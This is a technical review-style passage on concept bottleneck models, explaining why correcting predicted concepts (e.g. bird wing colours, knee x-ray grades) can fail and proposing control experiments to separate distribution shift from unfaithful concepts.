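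Suppose half the birds have a yellow body, half have a yellow crown, and 95% have both or neither. With the true joint probabilities, −log *p* is 0.74 for a bird with both and 3.69 for a bird with only a yellow body. A model that treats the two concepts as independent would miss this difference, because it would give all four combinations a probability of 0.25. But a full table of joint probabilities grows exponentially with the number of concepts, as Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*. They instead model the dependence through a smaller set of continuous hidden variables.

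A Mahalanobis distance is a simpler option. It needs only the mean *μ* of the reference vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the concepts vary together:

$$D^2 = (\hat c - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\hat c - \mu)$$

*D*² gives more weight to departures in directions where the reference vectors vary little. If the vectors follow a normal distribution in *k* dimensions, *D*² has a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom, so we can flag any vector whose *D*² is above the 95th percentile. This cut-off is 5.99 for two concepts and about 138 for 112 concepts. A bird that is yellow on both parts has a *D*² of 1.05, while one that is yellow only on the body has a *D*² of 20, well above the cut-off. Stochastic concept bottleneck models already fit a multivariate normal distribution to the concepts, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that they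 use the distribution's confidence region when they apply corrections.

Yes/no concepts are far from normal, however, and this causes some problems:

- The chi-squared probabilities can be badly wrong. Under a normal distribution, about one bird in 22,000 would have a *D*² of 20 or more. In the example, one in 20 does.
- Exclusive concepts make Σ impossible to invert, because their sum never varies. The usual workaround, a pseudo-inverse, ignores exactly the direction in which a double colour departs from the data. With three equally common wing colours, it gives the impossible vector (1, 1, 0) a *D*² of 2, the same as a real red wing. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of Σ fixes this: the impossible vector then scores 35 and the red wing 1.9.
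- The bird data have too few distinct vectors. The covariance of 112 concepts has 6,328 separate entries, and 200 vectors estimate them poorly. Even if the concepts were normal, a new vector from the same distribution would score about 260 on average, so the cut-off of 138 would reject nearly all of them.

### Setting the threshold on held-out vectors

Setting the threshold from held-out data avoids assuming a normal distribution. We score vectors that come from the same source as the reference set but were not used to build it, and use the 95th percentile of their scores as the threshold. About 5% of ordinary vectors will exceed it, so a batch of edited vectors is unusual only if clearly more than 5% of them do.

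For a sequentially or jointly trained predictor, the held-out vectors are the encoder's uncorrected predictions on new photographs. For an independently trained one, they are true vectors. In the bird data, however, a new photograph of a cardinal has the same true vector as the cardinals in training, so its distance is zero. The threshold is then also zero, and the check reverts to exact matching.

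We can avoid this by holding out whole species. We remove one species from the reference set, measure the distance from its vector to the nearest of the other 199, and repeat for all 200. We use the 95th percentile of these distances as the threshold, since it shows how far a real but unfamiliar species can lie from the known ones. This threshold is lenient. If most species differ from their nearest neighbour in several concepts, a vector with one or two wrong values will pass, even though *f* was never trained on it.

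The vector should also be scored before the edit. An uncorrected prediction can already be out of distribution for an independently trained predictor, in which case a high score after the edit doesn't show that the correction caused the problem.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers have rarely measured plausibility in concept space, and apparently never for the vectors that human corrections produce. Verghese and colleagues suggest that future training could favour plausible intermediate vectors, which would require a plausibility score, but they did not score any vectors. Lai and colleagues, who repeated their bird experiments, separate the harm of corrections from the benefit but do not sort the corrections by plausibility.

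The best-known out-of-distribution detector in a concept-based model, from *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), checks images. The model encodes an image into a set of concepts and other factors, and can decode these back into an image. Each class has a prototype, the average position of its encodings. The model rejects an image if its encoding is too far from every prototype or if the decoded image differs too much from the original. Marconato and colleagues set both thresholds to include 95% of the training examples.

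The GlanceNets paper tests the detector on leakage. Models trained only on handwritten 4s and 5s had to tell even from odd among the other eight digits, which should be impossible if the two concepts encode only whether a digit is a 4 or a 5. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored about 28% on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The GlanceNet scored about 30% without the detector and about 2% with the detector, which rejected about 85% of the images.

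The prototype test could in principle also score an edited vector, though Marconato and colleagues did not try this. GlanceNets withhold a prediction when they detect a foreign input, as *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) describes, but after an incomplete correction it would make more sense to request further corrections.

Uncertainty in concept predictions can help identify an out-of-distribution image, but it is useless for detecting an out-of-distribution edit. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues found that concept predictions are more uncertain on noisy photographs, and their model uses this uncertainty to limit leaked information. But a correction replaces an uncertain value with a certain one, so uncertainty falls even when the resulting combination of concepts is unusual. For the shaded cardinal, correcting the wing lowers the total entropy from 1.19 to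 0.72 bits while the distance to the nearest training vector rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

Dominici and colleagues measure plausibility in concept space, including on the bird data. Their model generates counterfactuals, which are small changes to the concepts that would change the label. They compare the generated vectors with true ones by dividing the number of concepts present in both by the number present in either, and they also measure similarity to the training samples. Both measures would work for human corrections, but a generator trained to produce vectors close to real ones is likely to score better than a person who stops halfway through the corrections.

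An experiment by Shin and colleagues comes closest to showing what happens when an edit produces a vector that isn't in the training set. They set the concepts of hidden body parts to zero, so a black tern with a hidden wing, for example, is left with no wing colour. The error kept rising as they edited more concepts, and ended at more than seven times its initial value. But the zeros were also false for the species, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar vectors from the effect of false concept values.

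### Plausibility and correctness

A high score does not show that the output is wrong. All the scores above depend only on the vector and the reference set, so they are identical for predictors P, Q and R from the wing-colour example, even though the predictors' outputs for the vector (1, 1, 0) differ. Researchers can use the scores to compare harm between plausible and implausible edits, but they cannot determine a particular prediction from a score alone.

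A low score also does not show that the output is right. For the shaded cardinal, fixing only the crown gives a vector close to the tanager's. Fixing only the wing gives a vector eight times as far from the training data, but its nearest neighbour is the right species.

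## Other reasons a correct edit can fail

A correct edit can also fail when the combination of concepts is familiar. If the label predictor trained on true concept vectors, the harm from an unseen combination appears while related concepts are still wrong and disappears once all of them are right, because the vector then resembles those in training. The causes below can leave harm, or a lack of benefit, even after a full correction. Several of them are also distribution shifts, but in the size of a number, the residual or the photograph rather than the combination of concepts.

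### The concept value carries something else

Koh and colleagues produced a misaligned concept on purpose. Their knee x-ray models predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, and correcting two of the ten clinical measurements cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Their main joint model weighted the concept loss at *λ* = 1. They also trained a control model with *λ* = 0.01, so that accuracy on the grade mattered far more than accuracy on the concepts. In the control model, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the error.

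The patients and annotations were the same for both models, so the true combinations were equally ordinary. The meaning of the numbers differed because the encoder's "bone spur" value was free to drift, and the label predictor *f* learned to use the drifted value. Such drift cannot be identified from *λ* alone. Koh and colleagues also used 0.01 for their joint bird model, which got only 3.1% of concepts wrong. The bird and x-ray models use different loss functions, so the same *λ* has different effects in them.

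Leakage can make an edit fail even when the encoder is right about the concept. If *f* distinguishes cardinals from tanagers by a "red crown" score of 0.97 for cardinals and 0.91 for tanagers, someone who confirms a tanager's red crown replaces 0.91 with 1 and moves the prediction towards "cardinal". The concepts' yes/no values are the same before and after the edit, so a new combination of concepts can't be the cause of the shift.

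A result from dermatology may be a real case of this. Shin and colleagues trained models on SkinCon, a dataset of 3,230 photographs of skin disease, to predict from 22 concepts whether a lesion was benign or malignant. Under sequential and joint training, corrections raised the average error, whichever rule they used to choose the next concept to correct. With joint training, corrections did not reduce the error at any value of *λ* they tried (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5).

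The sequential result is informative because the label loss never reaches the encoder in sequential training, so the encoder was not trained to distort its concepts to predict malignancy. Its probabilities could still carry extra information, however. A lesion scored at 0.6 for some concept may differ in other ways from one scored at 0.9, and replacing both scores with 1 erases that difference. Such information could also help the label predictor, because the 22 concepts don't fully determine the diagnosis. An error of about 29% remained after every concept was corrected.

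Shin and colleagues hypothesize that limited concepts and leakage caused the harm, but they did not measure the leakage. Alternatively, *f* may have handled exact zeros and ones badly after training on probabilities. An unseen combination is not a natural explanation, because the harm appeared under every rule for choosing concepts, whereas harm from an unseen combination should depend strongly on which related concepts are still wrong.

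### The inserted number has the wrong size

The right answer to "is the wing red?" still has to be converted into a number that *f* can use. For the knee x-rays, the concepts are graded measurements, so the true grade can be copied in directly. In Koh and colleagues' sequentially and jointly trained bird models, *f* takes unbounded scores instead, so the 5th percentile of the scores over the training photographs represents "absent" and the 95th represents "present".

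These percentiles can be odd choices for an individual concept. The rarest bird concepts occur in ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of photographs. If the encoder ranks the photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile is the lowest score among photographs that have the concept, so a correction to "present" inserts a value that indicates the concept only very weakly.

The opposite happens with "absent". About 80% of the concept values in the bird data are zeros, so for a typical concept the 5th percentile is lower than the scores of about 94% of the photographs that lack it. A full correction could insert about 90 of these unusually low scores at once. Each score is within the range in *f*'s training data, and together they describe the right species, but few if any real photographs would score that low on all of those concepts.

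Corrections worked less well on the sequential and joint bird models than on the independent one, and they did not improve the joint model's accuracy. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentiles were part of the reason. To test this, they trained another joint model that passed probabilities between 0 and 1 to its label predictor, so they could insert the true values directly. Its error before correction was higher (22.4% against 19.9%), but corrections worked better on it. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because converting the scores to probabilities also changes how *f* learns and how easily it can use small differences between confident predictions.

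The size of the inserted number can't be the whole explanation, because the training scheme mattered on the knee x-rays too:

| Training scheme | Input to *f* in training | X-ray error before correction | Bird error before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predicted concepts | 0.418 | 19.9% |

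The independent x-ray model was slightly worse than the other two before any correction and better than both after all ten concepts were corrected. The corrections did not use percentiles, so the likely reason is the one Koh and colleagues give, that its label predictor was trained on true concept values while the others were trained on predicted ones. This is a distribution shift, but it affects full corrections as well as partial ones.

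*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an example in which edits insert the same meaning but differ in size. Its model compares an image's concept activations with those of a text description of each class. The best edit added a fixed amount, half the 90th percentile of the positive activations, to every concept labelled as present. On ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of photograph, this corrected 41% of the wrong predictions and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. On the bird data, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. Replacing the whole layer of concept activations with binary labels did worse than adding this small offset.

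A control experiment shows that the gain depended on which concepts were raised. With the same labels shuffled among the concepts, accuracy was 81.08% on ImageNet and only 53.54% on the birds. So the model did use the named concepts roughly as intended, and an experimenter who tried only binary replacement could have wrongly concluded that it didn't.

The size of the numbers may not be the only reason binary replacement does harm. It also sets every concept without a positive label to zero, including visible ones that the labelling missed. The gain from the offset may also be overstated. For the training images, an object detector looked only for concepts listed under the image's true class. If the test labels were made the same way, raising the labelled concepts gives the model a hint about the true class.

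If an edit fails because of the size of the inserted number, changing that number should change the result, even though the yes/no answers stay the same. Rescaling would not remove an unseen combination of yes/no values, although it might weaken the combination's effect.

### The residual no longer fits the corrected concept

In a strict bottleneck, an incomplete concept set doesn't fully determine the label, even after every available concept is corrected. In a synthetic task by Shin and colleagues, correcting all available concepts reduced the error to zero when no concepts were hidden, but only to about 13% when half were hidden. The corrections still helped, so an incomplete concept set can limit their benefit without causing harm.

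A residual raises that limit but introduces a new way to fail. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a residual is worth using despite this risk, because real concept sets are usually incomplete and a model that allows no leakage is often too inaccurate to use. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck classified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled residual entries reached 73.3%, with almost the same concept accuracy.

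Some of the leaky models that Espinosa Zarlenga tested responded to corrections at least as well as the independent bottleneck, so leakage does not necessarily make them fail. Other leaky models barely responded, including a large hybrid model trained on the ordinary loss, but the hybrid responded well when its training also penalised errors made with all concepts corrected. Its label predictor then gave weight to much the same concepts as the independent bottleneck's. For an average species, the two predictors shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 2.0 without the extra penalty and 4.5 between two independent models trained from different random seeds.

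Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the representation approximately meets two conditions. For a model with one concept *C* and a residual *Z*, they are

$$\text{sufficiency: } I(Y; Z \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \qquad\qquad \text{localisation: } I(Y; \hat C \mid Z) \approx I(Y; C)$$

Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information about the label that the input *X* provides beyond the true concept. Localisation means that the concept's own information about the label is in the part of the representation that a correction overwrites and isn't duplicated in the residual.

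Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga himself, replied with a theorem. It states that both conditions can hold as closely as one likes while a correct edit does an arbitrarily large amount of harm. The proof is a small example:

1. The known concept *C* and an omitted concept *U* are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label is a number, *Y* = *C* + *bU*, with *b* greater than 1.
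2. The encoder predicts *C* wrongly with probability *p*, which is less than ½. Its prediction is *Ĉ*.
3. The residual is *Z* = *Ĉ* ⊕ *U*, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. *Z* therefore records whether the omitted concept differs from the *predicted* one.
4. The label predictor recovers *U* by comparing the concept entry with the residual, and outputs *f*(*c*, *z*) = *c* + *b*(*c* ⊕ *z*).

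Before any correction, *Ĉ* ⊕ *Z* equals *U*, so the output is *Ĉ* + *bU*. The output is off by 1 when the encoder is wrong and exact otherwise, so the average squared error is *p*.

A correction replaces *Ĉ* with *C* and leaves *Z* unchanged. If the encoder was wrong, *f* compares the residual with a different value and recovers the opposite of *U*. The table shows this for *b* = 3 when the encoder predicted 0 and the true concept is 1.

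| *U* | True label | *Z* | Output before correction | Output after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In both rows the correction removes an error of 1 and creates an error of 3. In general it raises the average squared error from *p* to *b*²*p*, and every edit that changes anything makes the prediction worse.

The four possible pairs of concept and residual are equally common both before and after the correction, so no combination is new to *f*. A plausibility score like those for concept vectors would not detect anything unusual, even if it included the residual. The correction changes the relation between the pair and the label. Verghese and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their paper that a correction can push the concepts and residual out of distribution together. This may well happen in trained networks, but their theorem doesn't depend on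 it.

The faithfulness of the concept in this example is debatable. The first term of *f* uses the concept in its named meaning, as a contribution of 0 or 1 to the label. The second term also uses it as a key for decoding the residual, a use unrelated to its name. If faithfulness requires *f* to use the concept only in its named meaning, then the concept is unfaithful here.

### How much the theorem settles

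The phrase "arbitrarily large" depends on the scale of the label. To make the conditions hold closely, *p* has to be small, since the residual falls short of sufficiency by the binary entropy of *p*. At *p* = 0.001 the shortfall is about 0.011 bits out of 1. With *b* = 100, a correction then raises the average squared error from 0.001 to 10, but the labels themselves now run from 0 to 101. The variance of *Y* is (1 + *b*²)/4, so the harm divided by that variance is

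$$\frac{(b^2-1)\,p}{(1+b^2)/4} \;<\; 4p$$

In this example, the average harm relative to the spread of the labels approaches zero as sufficiency becomes exact, but the harm to the few cases that needed correcting remains severe.

The theorem also refutes a stronger claim than Espinosa Zarlenga's most careful one. He writes that benign leakage is necessary for a model to be accurate and respond well to corrections, but cannot guarantee this, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The example adds to that caveat, because a better label predictor could not fix the failure. With the residual unchanged, the lowest average squared error that any *f* can achieve on corrected inputs is *b*²*p*(1 − *p*). For *b* = 3 and *p* = 0.1 this is 0.81, compared with 0.9 for the original *f* and 0.1 before the correction.

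If the residual *Z* were just *U*, correcting the concept would reduce the error from *p* to 0. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends training the whole model to be accurate with all concepts corrected, which would favour that residual. So the theorem counts against treating his two conditions as a guarantee, but not against his training method, at least for full corrections.

Experiments by Verghese and colleagues give better evidence of how often residuals cause trouble in practice. Their synthetic task has five annotated concepts and between two and 15 unannotated ones, and a setting controls how much the label depends on the unannotated concepts. All models were hybrids, and the researchers tested every subset and order of corrections. Greater dependence on the unannotated concepts was associated with more harm after full correction and a larger share of harmful correction paths, but not clearly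 with the worst harm along a path.

They repeated the test on birds with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. The harm was again greater with less complete sets, both partway through correction and after it was complete. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. An unseen combination of named concepts is a poor explanation for harm that remains when every named concept is set to its true value. But the hybrids had trained on predicted concepts, so some of the harm may come from the change to true values rather than from the residual.

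Cases where the edited concept vector is common in training help separate a residual problem from a combination problem. When an edit does harm in these cases, the cause can be a residual that still favours the old label, or one that *f* decodes differently after the edit.

### The photograph itself is unfamiliar

A residual can also fail because the image is unlike the training images. The extra information that makes a model accurate on ordinary photographs becomes misleading on noisy ones, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove that information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

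One experiment compared concept corrections on clean photographs and on copies with black and white specks. In a plain bottleneck, the accuracy gap between the two sets shrank as more concepts were corrected and disappeared once all of them were. A concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy copies even with every concept corrected, because its corrected vectors still depend on the photograph.

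This comparison rules out an unseen combination of concept values as the cause. The clean and noisy copies show the same bird and receive the same true values, so if the combination were the problem, a full correction should fail on both. It fails only on the noisy copy, so the cause must be something that the correction leaves in place.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed a model called MixCEM to limit the damage. It splits the vector for each concept into a fixed part, which is the same for every photograph, and a part computed from the photograph. For concept *i*, the vectors for "present" (+) and "absent" (−) are

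$$c_i^{(\pm)} = \bar c_i^{(\pm)} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{(\pm)}(x)$$

Here *c̄* is the fixed part, *r*(*x*) is the part that depends on the photograph, and *H* is the entropy in bits of the predicted probability *p̂*. A prediction of 0.99 lets through 92% of the photograph's contribution, 0.9 lets through 53%, and 0.5 lets through none. This works because concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images. During training, the model also drops the photograph's part at random and learns to predict the label from the fixed parts alone.

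On clean bird images, MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model (76.5% versus 76.7%). With a quarter of the concepts and specks on 5% of the pixels, it scored 29.7% before any correction, while the concept embedding model scored 24.1%. MixCEM's advantage was larger after corrections. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, it was more accurate than the concept embedding model by up to about 48%.

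MixCEM does not fully solve the problem. When the concept set is incomplete, corrections on noisy images don't always restore the model's accuracy on clean ones. The gate can also fail if the encoder makes a wrong prediction with high confidence on an unusual image. If the noise also hides a concept from the human expert, nobody can correct it, so some misleading information may remain.

Leakage poisoning by definition involves a distribution shift, but it is little evidence of what a concept means on ordinary images. If correcting the "red wing" entry fails on a noisy photograph, the model's response to corrections isn't robust, but the same entry may behave properly on clean photographs.

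### The vectors for "present" and "absent" are nearly the same

A correction can also fail because it inserts almost no information. Write *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ for the vectors that a model inserts for "present" and "absent". With a linear label predictor, choosing "present" instead of "absent" changes the lead of species *y* over species *y′* by

$$(w_y - w_{y'}) \cdot (v^+ - v^-)$$

where *w* now holds a species' weights for that concept. If the two vectors are nearly identical, this is close to zero unless the weights are huge.

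Skirzynski, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, report this problem in a probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM), which represents concepts as uncertain positions in a vector space. Corrections inserted nearly identical vectors for "present" and "absent", so correcting a concept to either value had almost the same effect.

The result may not apply to every ProbCBM. Espinosa Zarlenga found that one trained on 22 bird concepts did benefit from corrections. Whether the two vectors end up far enough apart presumably depends on the data and the training, so it is worth comparing them before drawing conclusions from corrections that don't help.

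If the vectors are the problem, a deliberately wrong edit should give almost the same label as a right one. Editing could still have an effect, because either vector may differ from the one the encoder produced for the photograph. If the problem is an unseen combination, right and wrong edits would normally give different results, since they create different concept vectors.

This failure can occur without any distribution shift, and whether it counts as unfaithfulness depends on which part of the model is being assessed. The encoder may recognise the concept accurately, and its own vectors may still carry information that *f* uses. But the inserted vectors don't express the concept, so the correction can't test how *f* uses the concept.

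### When shift and unfaithfulness occur together

These causes can overlap. In the x-ray model with *λ* = 0.01, unfaithfulness and distribution shift both arose because the encoder's values drifted away from the annotated ones. The drifted values no longer meant what their names described, and the annotated values were out of distribution for the label predictor, which had trained on the drifted ones. Showing that the corrected vectors were out of distribution would therefore not show that the concepts in that model were faithful.

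In an independently trained model, an unfaithful encoder can cause unseen combinations. If the encoder uses the head to score the wing and tail, a misleading head can make both scores match another species. Correcting only the wing then gives *f* a mixture of two species. This unfamiliar mixture is the immediate cause of any harm, but it arose because the encoder didn't use the wing or tail.

Correcting every concept would hide that fault. The label predictor was trained on true concept values, and a full correction replaces all of the encoder's output with them, so on complete bird data the predicted label is correct no matter how inaccurate the encoder's wing predictions are.

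A model can respond well to corrections without being trained to predict the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary image classifier, assigned 22 of its internal units to bird concepts, and trained it to give the right label when those units were overwritten with the true values. The training did not reward the units for predicting the concepts. Corrections still improved the classifier's accuracy, and the units tracked their concepts moderately well, averaging 81% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The label predictor had learned to use the inserted values, although the encoder's own values were still a much less reliable indication of the same concepts.

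## Control experiments that separate the causes

When a correct edit makes a prediction worse, the cause may be an unfaithful concept or an unfamiliar combination of concepts. To tell these apart, an experimenter can change something that should matter under only one explanation and see whether the harm changes too. The table lists six ways to do this. "Shift" means that the edit produced a combination of concept values that the label predictor *f* was not trained on.

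| Control | If the concept is unfaithful | If the cause is shift |
|---|---|---|
| Re-enter values that were already right | The label may change | The label stays the same |
| Correct one concept, then several, then all | Harm may remain at the end | Harm appears partway and then disappears |
| Sort the edits by plausibility | Harm is common in both groups | Harm is concentrated in the implausible edits |
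| Correct the related concepts first and the target last | The last edit still fails | The last edit helps |
| Insert wrong values as well as right ones | Wrong values may do no more damage than right ones | Right values help and wrong ones hurt wherever the vectors are plausible |
| Retrain *f* on edited vectors | Harm may remain or disappear | Harm disappears |

These are tendencies, since a residual or a wrong annotation can also affect the outcome.

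The comparisons work only if everything else stays fixed. Lai and colleagues compare two models only on identical correction events, meaning the same photograph with the same concepts corrected, and they set their decision rules in advance. Both practices also help when testing a single model. The experimenter should also fix the inserted numbers. If *f* takes unbounded scores, knowing that the wing is red doesn't determine which score to insert, because the score can also carry other information about the photograph. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that the usual 5th and 95th percentiles are a practical substitute for a distribution that the model doesn't define. The experimenter should therefore run all the controls with one choice of numbers and repeat a few with another.

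### Photographs whose concepts are already right

The simplest control takes photographs for which the encoder got every concept right and replaces its predicted numbers with the yes/no values they already indicate. The combination still belongs to a real species, so under the shift explanation the label should not change. If it does change, either *f* was using something in the original numbers besides yes or no, or the new numbers are the wrong size.

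Shin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the bird data. They selected photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have had no effect. But the error kept rising as they edited more concepts, and ended at more than seven times its starting value.

Shin and colleagues traced the rise to a common rule for concepts that the photograph doesn't show, which they call "nullifying void concepts". Under this rule, someone who can't see a bird's wing enters zero for every wing concept. For a black tern with a hidden wing, "black wing" therefore changes from 1, the correct value for the species, to 0. The researchers compared edits with and without the rule and advise against using it for hidden parts.

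The experiment shows that the added error came from the values the experimenters entered, not from the encoder's predictions. Those predictions were all correct, and the model classified most of these photographs correctly from them. Its error before the intervention must have been below about 14%, since the error afterwards can't exceed 100%.

The encoder may still not be relying on the wing itself. If it correctly predicts "black wing" when the wing is hidden, it must have got the colour from something else in the photograph. By a strict standard this makes the concept unfaithful, but the edit failed for a different reason.

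The edited vector was almost certainly absent from the training data. All black terns in training share one concept vector, which includes a wing colour. Setting the whole colour group to zero gives a vector that would appear in the training data only if another species had no majority wing colour and matched the black tern on every other concept. A few species may lack a majority wing colour, but an exact match on the rest is very unlikely. As with predictors P, Q and R, training may barely constrain how *f* responds to a wing with no colour.

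The zeros were also false for the species, which could have raised the error without any distribution shift. A follow-up could compare two false edits to the tern's concept vector, one that removes its wing colour and one that changes it from black to brown. Both remove the evidence for a black wing, but the second also adds evidence for brown-winged species. If false values alone explained the error, we would expect the change to brown to raise it at least as much as the removal. If the removal raised it more, that would suggest that *f* handles an empty wing-colour group badly.

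### One correction, several, and all

The next control is to correct the target concept alone, then correct the other concepts in steps until all of them are right, recording the loss after each step. If distribution shift causes the harm, the loss should rise while the vector mixes right and wrong values, then fall as the vector approaches that of a real bird. Any harm that remains once all the concepts are right needs another explanation.

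Verghese and colleagues found this pattern in hybrid bird models whose training also penalised errors that remained when all concepts were corrected. Correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, by 0.0019. But when the researchers corrected them in 512 random orders, 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one state that was worse than no correction.

The harm was less serious than one might infer from the 91.2% figure. Lai and colleagues count an order as harmful if any of its 49 intermediate states raises the average loss by more than 0.00000001. The largest increase across all 512 orders averaged 0.0054 over the 80 concept sets. In similar bird models, they measured a loss of about 0.74 before any correction, so this increase was probably below 1%. The loss on individual photographs could still have risen much more, because these figures are averages over photographs.

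The pattern fits distribution shift, since the extra penalty trained *f* on fully corrected vectors but not on partially corrected ones. But it doesn't show which combination was out of distribution, because these models also have a residual, and a partial correction can conflict with the residual as well as with the other named concepts.

Full correction is a good reference point only if fully corrected vectors were common in training. Shin and colleagues also trained bird models on the crowdworkers' original marks, without the majority vote. Correcting concepts at random, or starting with the most uncertain ones, did not reduce the error. Even starting with the concepts that the encoder got most wrong, which requires knowing the right answers, reduced the error for only about ten concepts before it began to rise. Because these marks vary between photographs of the same species, the complete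 set for a new photograph may be a combination absent from *f*'s training data.

With species-level concepts and an independently trained *f*, full correction instead always gives the right label, so we can't learn anything about the encoder from the harm disappearing at the end.

### Sorting edits by plausibility

The third control scores how plausible each edited vector is relative to the vectors *f* was trained on, then compares how often plausible and implausible edits increase the loss. The experimenter should choose the plausibility threshold before looking at the losses, because it is easy to find one afterward that gives the desired answer.

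Implausible edits may do harm more often for reasons other than distribution shift. They tend to come from photographs with several wrong concepts, and those photographs may also be blurred or show unusual birds. The edits may also change the vector more. To reduce these differences, the experimenter can pair each implausible edit with a plausible one that has a similar starting loss, number of wrong concepts and size of change.

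In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) used a similar control for systems that detect unusual events in security footage. They described each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, removed parts of the graph, and used a generative model to produce the detector's input from what was left. Removing the chains of events that led to an outcome changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing the same number of random items. Both removals changed the input by about the same amount, so the size of the change couldn't explain the difference. Matching a concept edit and its control on size rules out the same explanation.

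### Correcting the related concepts first

Changing the order of the corrections allows a comparison within the same photograph. Suppose the encoder has mistaken a cardinal for a crow and output (0, 0) for "red wing" and "red crown". Correcting the wing first gives (1, 0), which no bird in the toy task has. Correcting the crown first gives the tanager's vector, (0, 1), so the wing edit then goes from one familiar vector to another, the cardinal's (1, 1).

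Here is a linear label predictor for which the order matters:

- crow: 2 + wing − 6 × crown
- tanager: −4 × wing + 2 × crown
- cardinal: −2 + 0.5 × wing + 3 × crown

It outputs the species with the highest score. The table's last column shows the loss on a cardinal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to "cardinal".

| Vector (wing, crown) | Crow | Tanager | Cardinal | Loss on a cardinal |
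|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 4.14 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | −4 | −1.5 | 4.51 |
| (0, 1) | −4 | 2 | 1 | 1.32 |
| (1, 1) | −3 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.04 |

The predictor *f* labels all three real species correctly. The correct wing edit raises the loss from 4.14 to 4.51 if it is made first, but lowers it from 1.32 to 0.04 if it is made after the crown edit. An experimenter who tried only the first order would record the wing intervention as harmful, even though *f* can use the wing concept correctly.

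The wing edit changes the three scores by the same amounts in both orders, because the effects of separate corrections on a linear predictor's scores add up. Lai and colleagues use this property. But the cardinal's main rival depends on whether the crown has been corrected. Before that correction, the main rival is the crow, which gains more from the wing edit than the cardinal does. Afterward, it is the tanager, which loses 4 points from the wing edit.

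With only two species there is one rival, so changing the order can't fix the edit. In predictor R from the wing-colour example, switching red on lowers the score by 1 whether black is still on or already off. Both orders pass through an impossible wing, with either two colours or none. For exclusive values, the experimenter should swap one valid value for another in a single step, which works in P, Q and R.

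When two concepts are closely correlated, such as "yellow body" and "yellow crown", correcting either one first gives a rare concept vector. Correcting both at once avoids this but doesn't show which correction helped. Photographs of species in which the two colours naturally differ are more useful.

The experimenter should correct only as many related concepts as it takes to make the vectors plausible. If the other concepts already identify the species, editing the target concept adds no further information.

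This control is most informative for sequentially and jointly trained models. An independently trained *f* that fits its training data labels every true vector correctly, so replacing one true vector with another always gives the correct label, even if the encoder's wing value is unrelated to wings.

### Inserting wrong values

Setting a concept to a deliberately incorrect value helps show whether *f* uses the concept at all. If *f* ignores it, neither the correct value nor an incorrect one changes the label. If the concept's entry has come to mean the opposite of its name, correct values make predictions worse and incorrect values improve them.

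*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* reports this test on birds, animals and celebrity faces. It compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model, and a new model whose training encourages groups of units in the image network to each support one concept. The experimenters replaced more and more predicted concepts with true values in one run and with false values in another. On the birds, the new model gained more than the embedding model from true values and lost more when all the values were false. Results on the other two datasets were similar.

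The paper interprets the stronger response in both directions as a sign that less information bypasses the concepts. It argues that the alternative explanation, a larger bottleneck in the new model, wouldn't account for the larger loss from false values. It also warns that the test doesn't measure leakage directly and that each curve comes from a single training run.

The evidence that better-organised units cause the stronger response is weaker. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the groups of units match the concepts. On the birds, the new model scored 0.617, the ordinary model 0.500 and the embedding model 0.362. But the new model's gain from true values only approached that of the ordinary model, so a higher score did not always go with a stronger response.

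Flipping every concept value is also a poor test of what the values mean. About 80% of the bird concepts are absent from a typical species, so flipping all 112 would describe a bird with about 90 properties, including many wing colours at once. Almost any predictor that depends on its inputs would fail on such a vector.

Researchers also disagree about how much wrong values should reduce accuracy. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) ran the same kind of test on text classifiers. Accuracy rose substantially as the experimenters corrected more concepts. It fell as they entered more random wrong values, but only slightly when they entered two. The paper presents this small drop as a strength, because experts make mistakes, and recommends a training method that reduces it further. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* would treat a weak response to wrong values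 as a possible sign of bypassing.

A better test of meaning is to set a concept to a false value that still gives a plausible vector, and to predict the resulting mistake. For example, switching off "red wing" for a correctly described cardinal gives the tanager's vector, so *f* should output "tanager". If it does, *f* has responded as the concept's name suggests. If *f* doesn't use the concept, the label will stay "cardinal". Distribution shift isn't a good explanation for either result, since both vectors are in-distribution.

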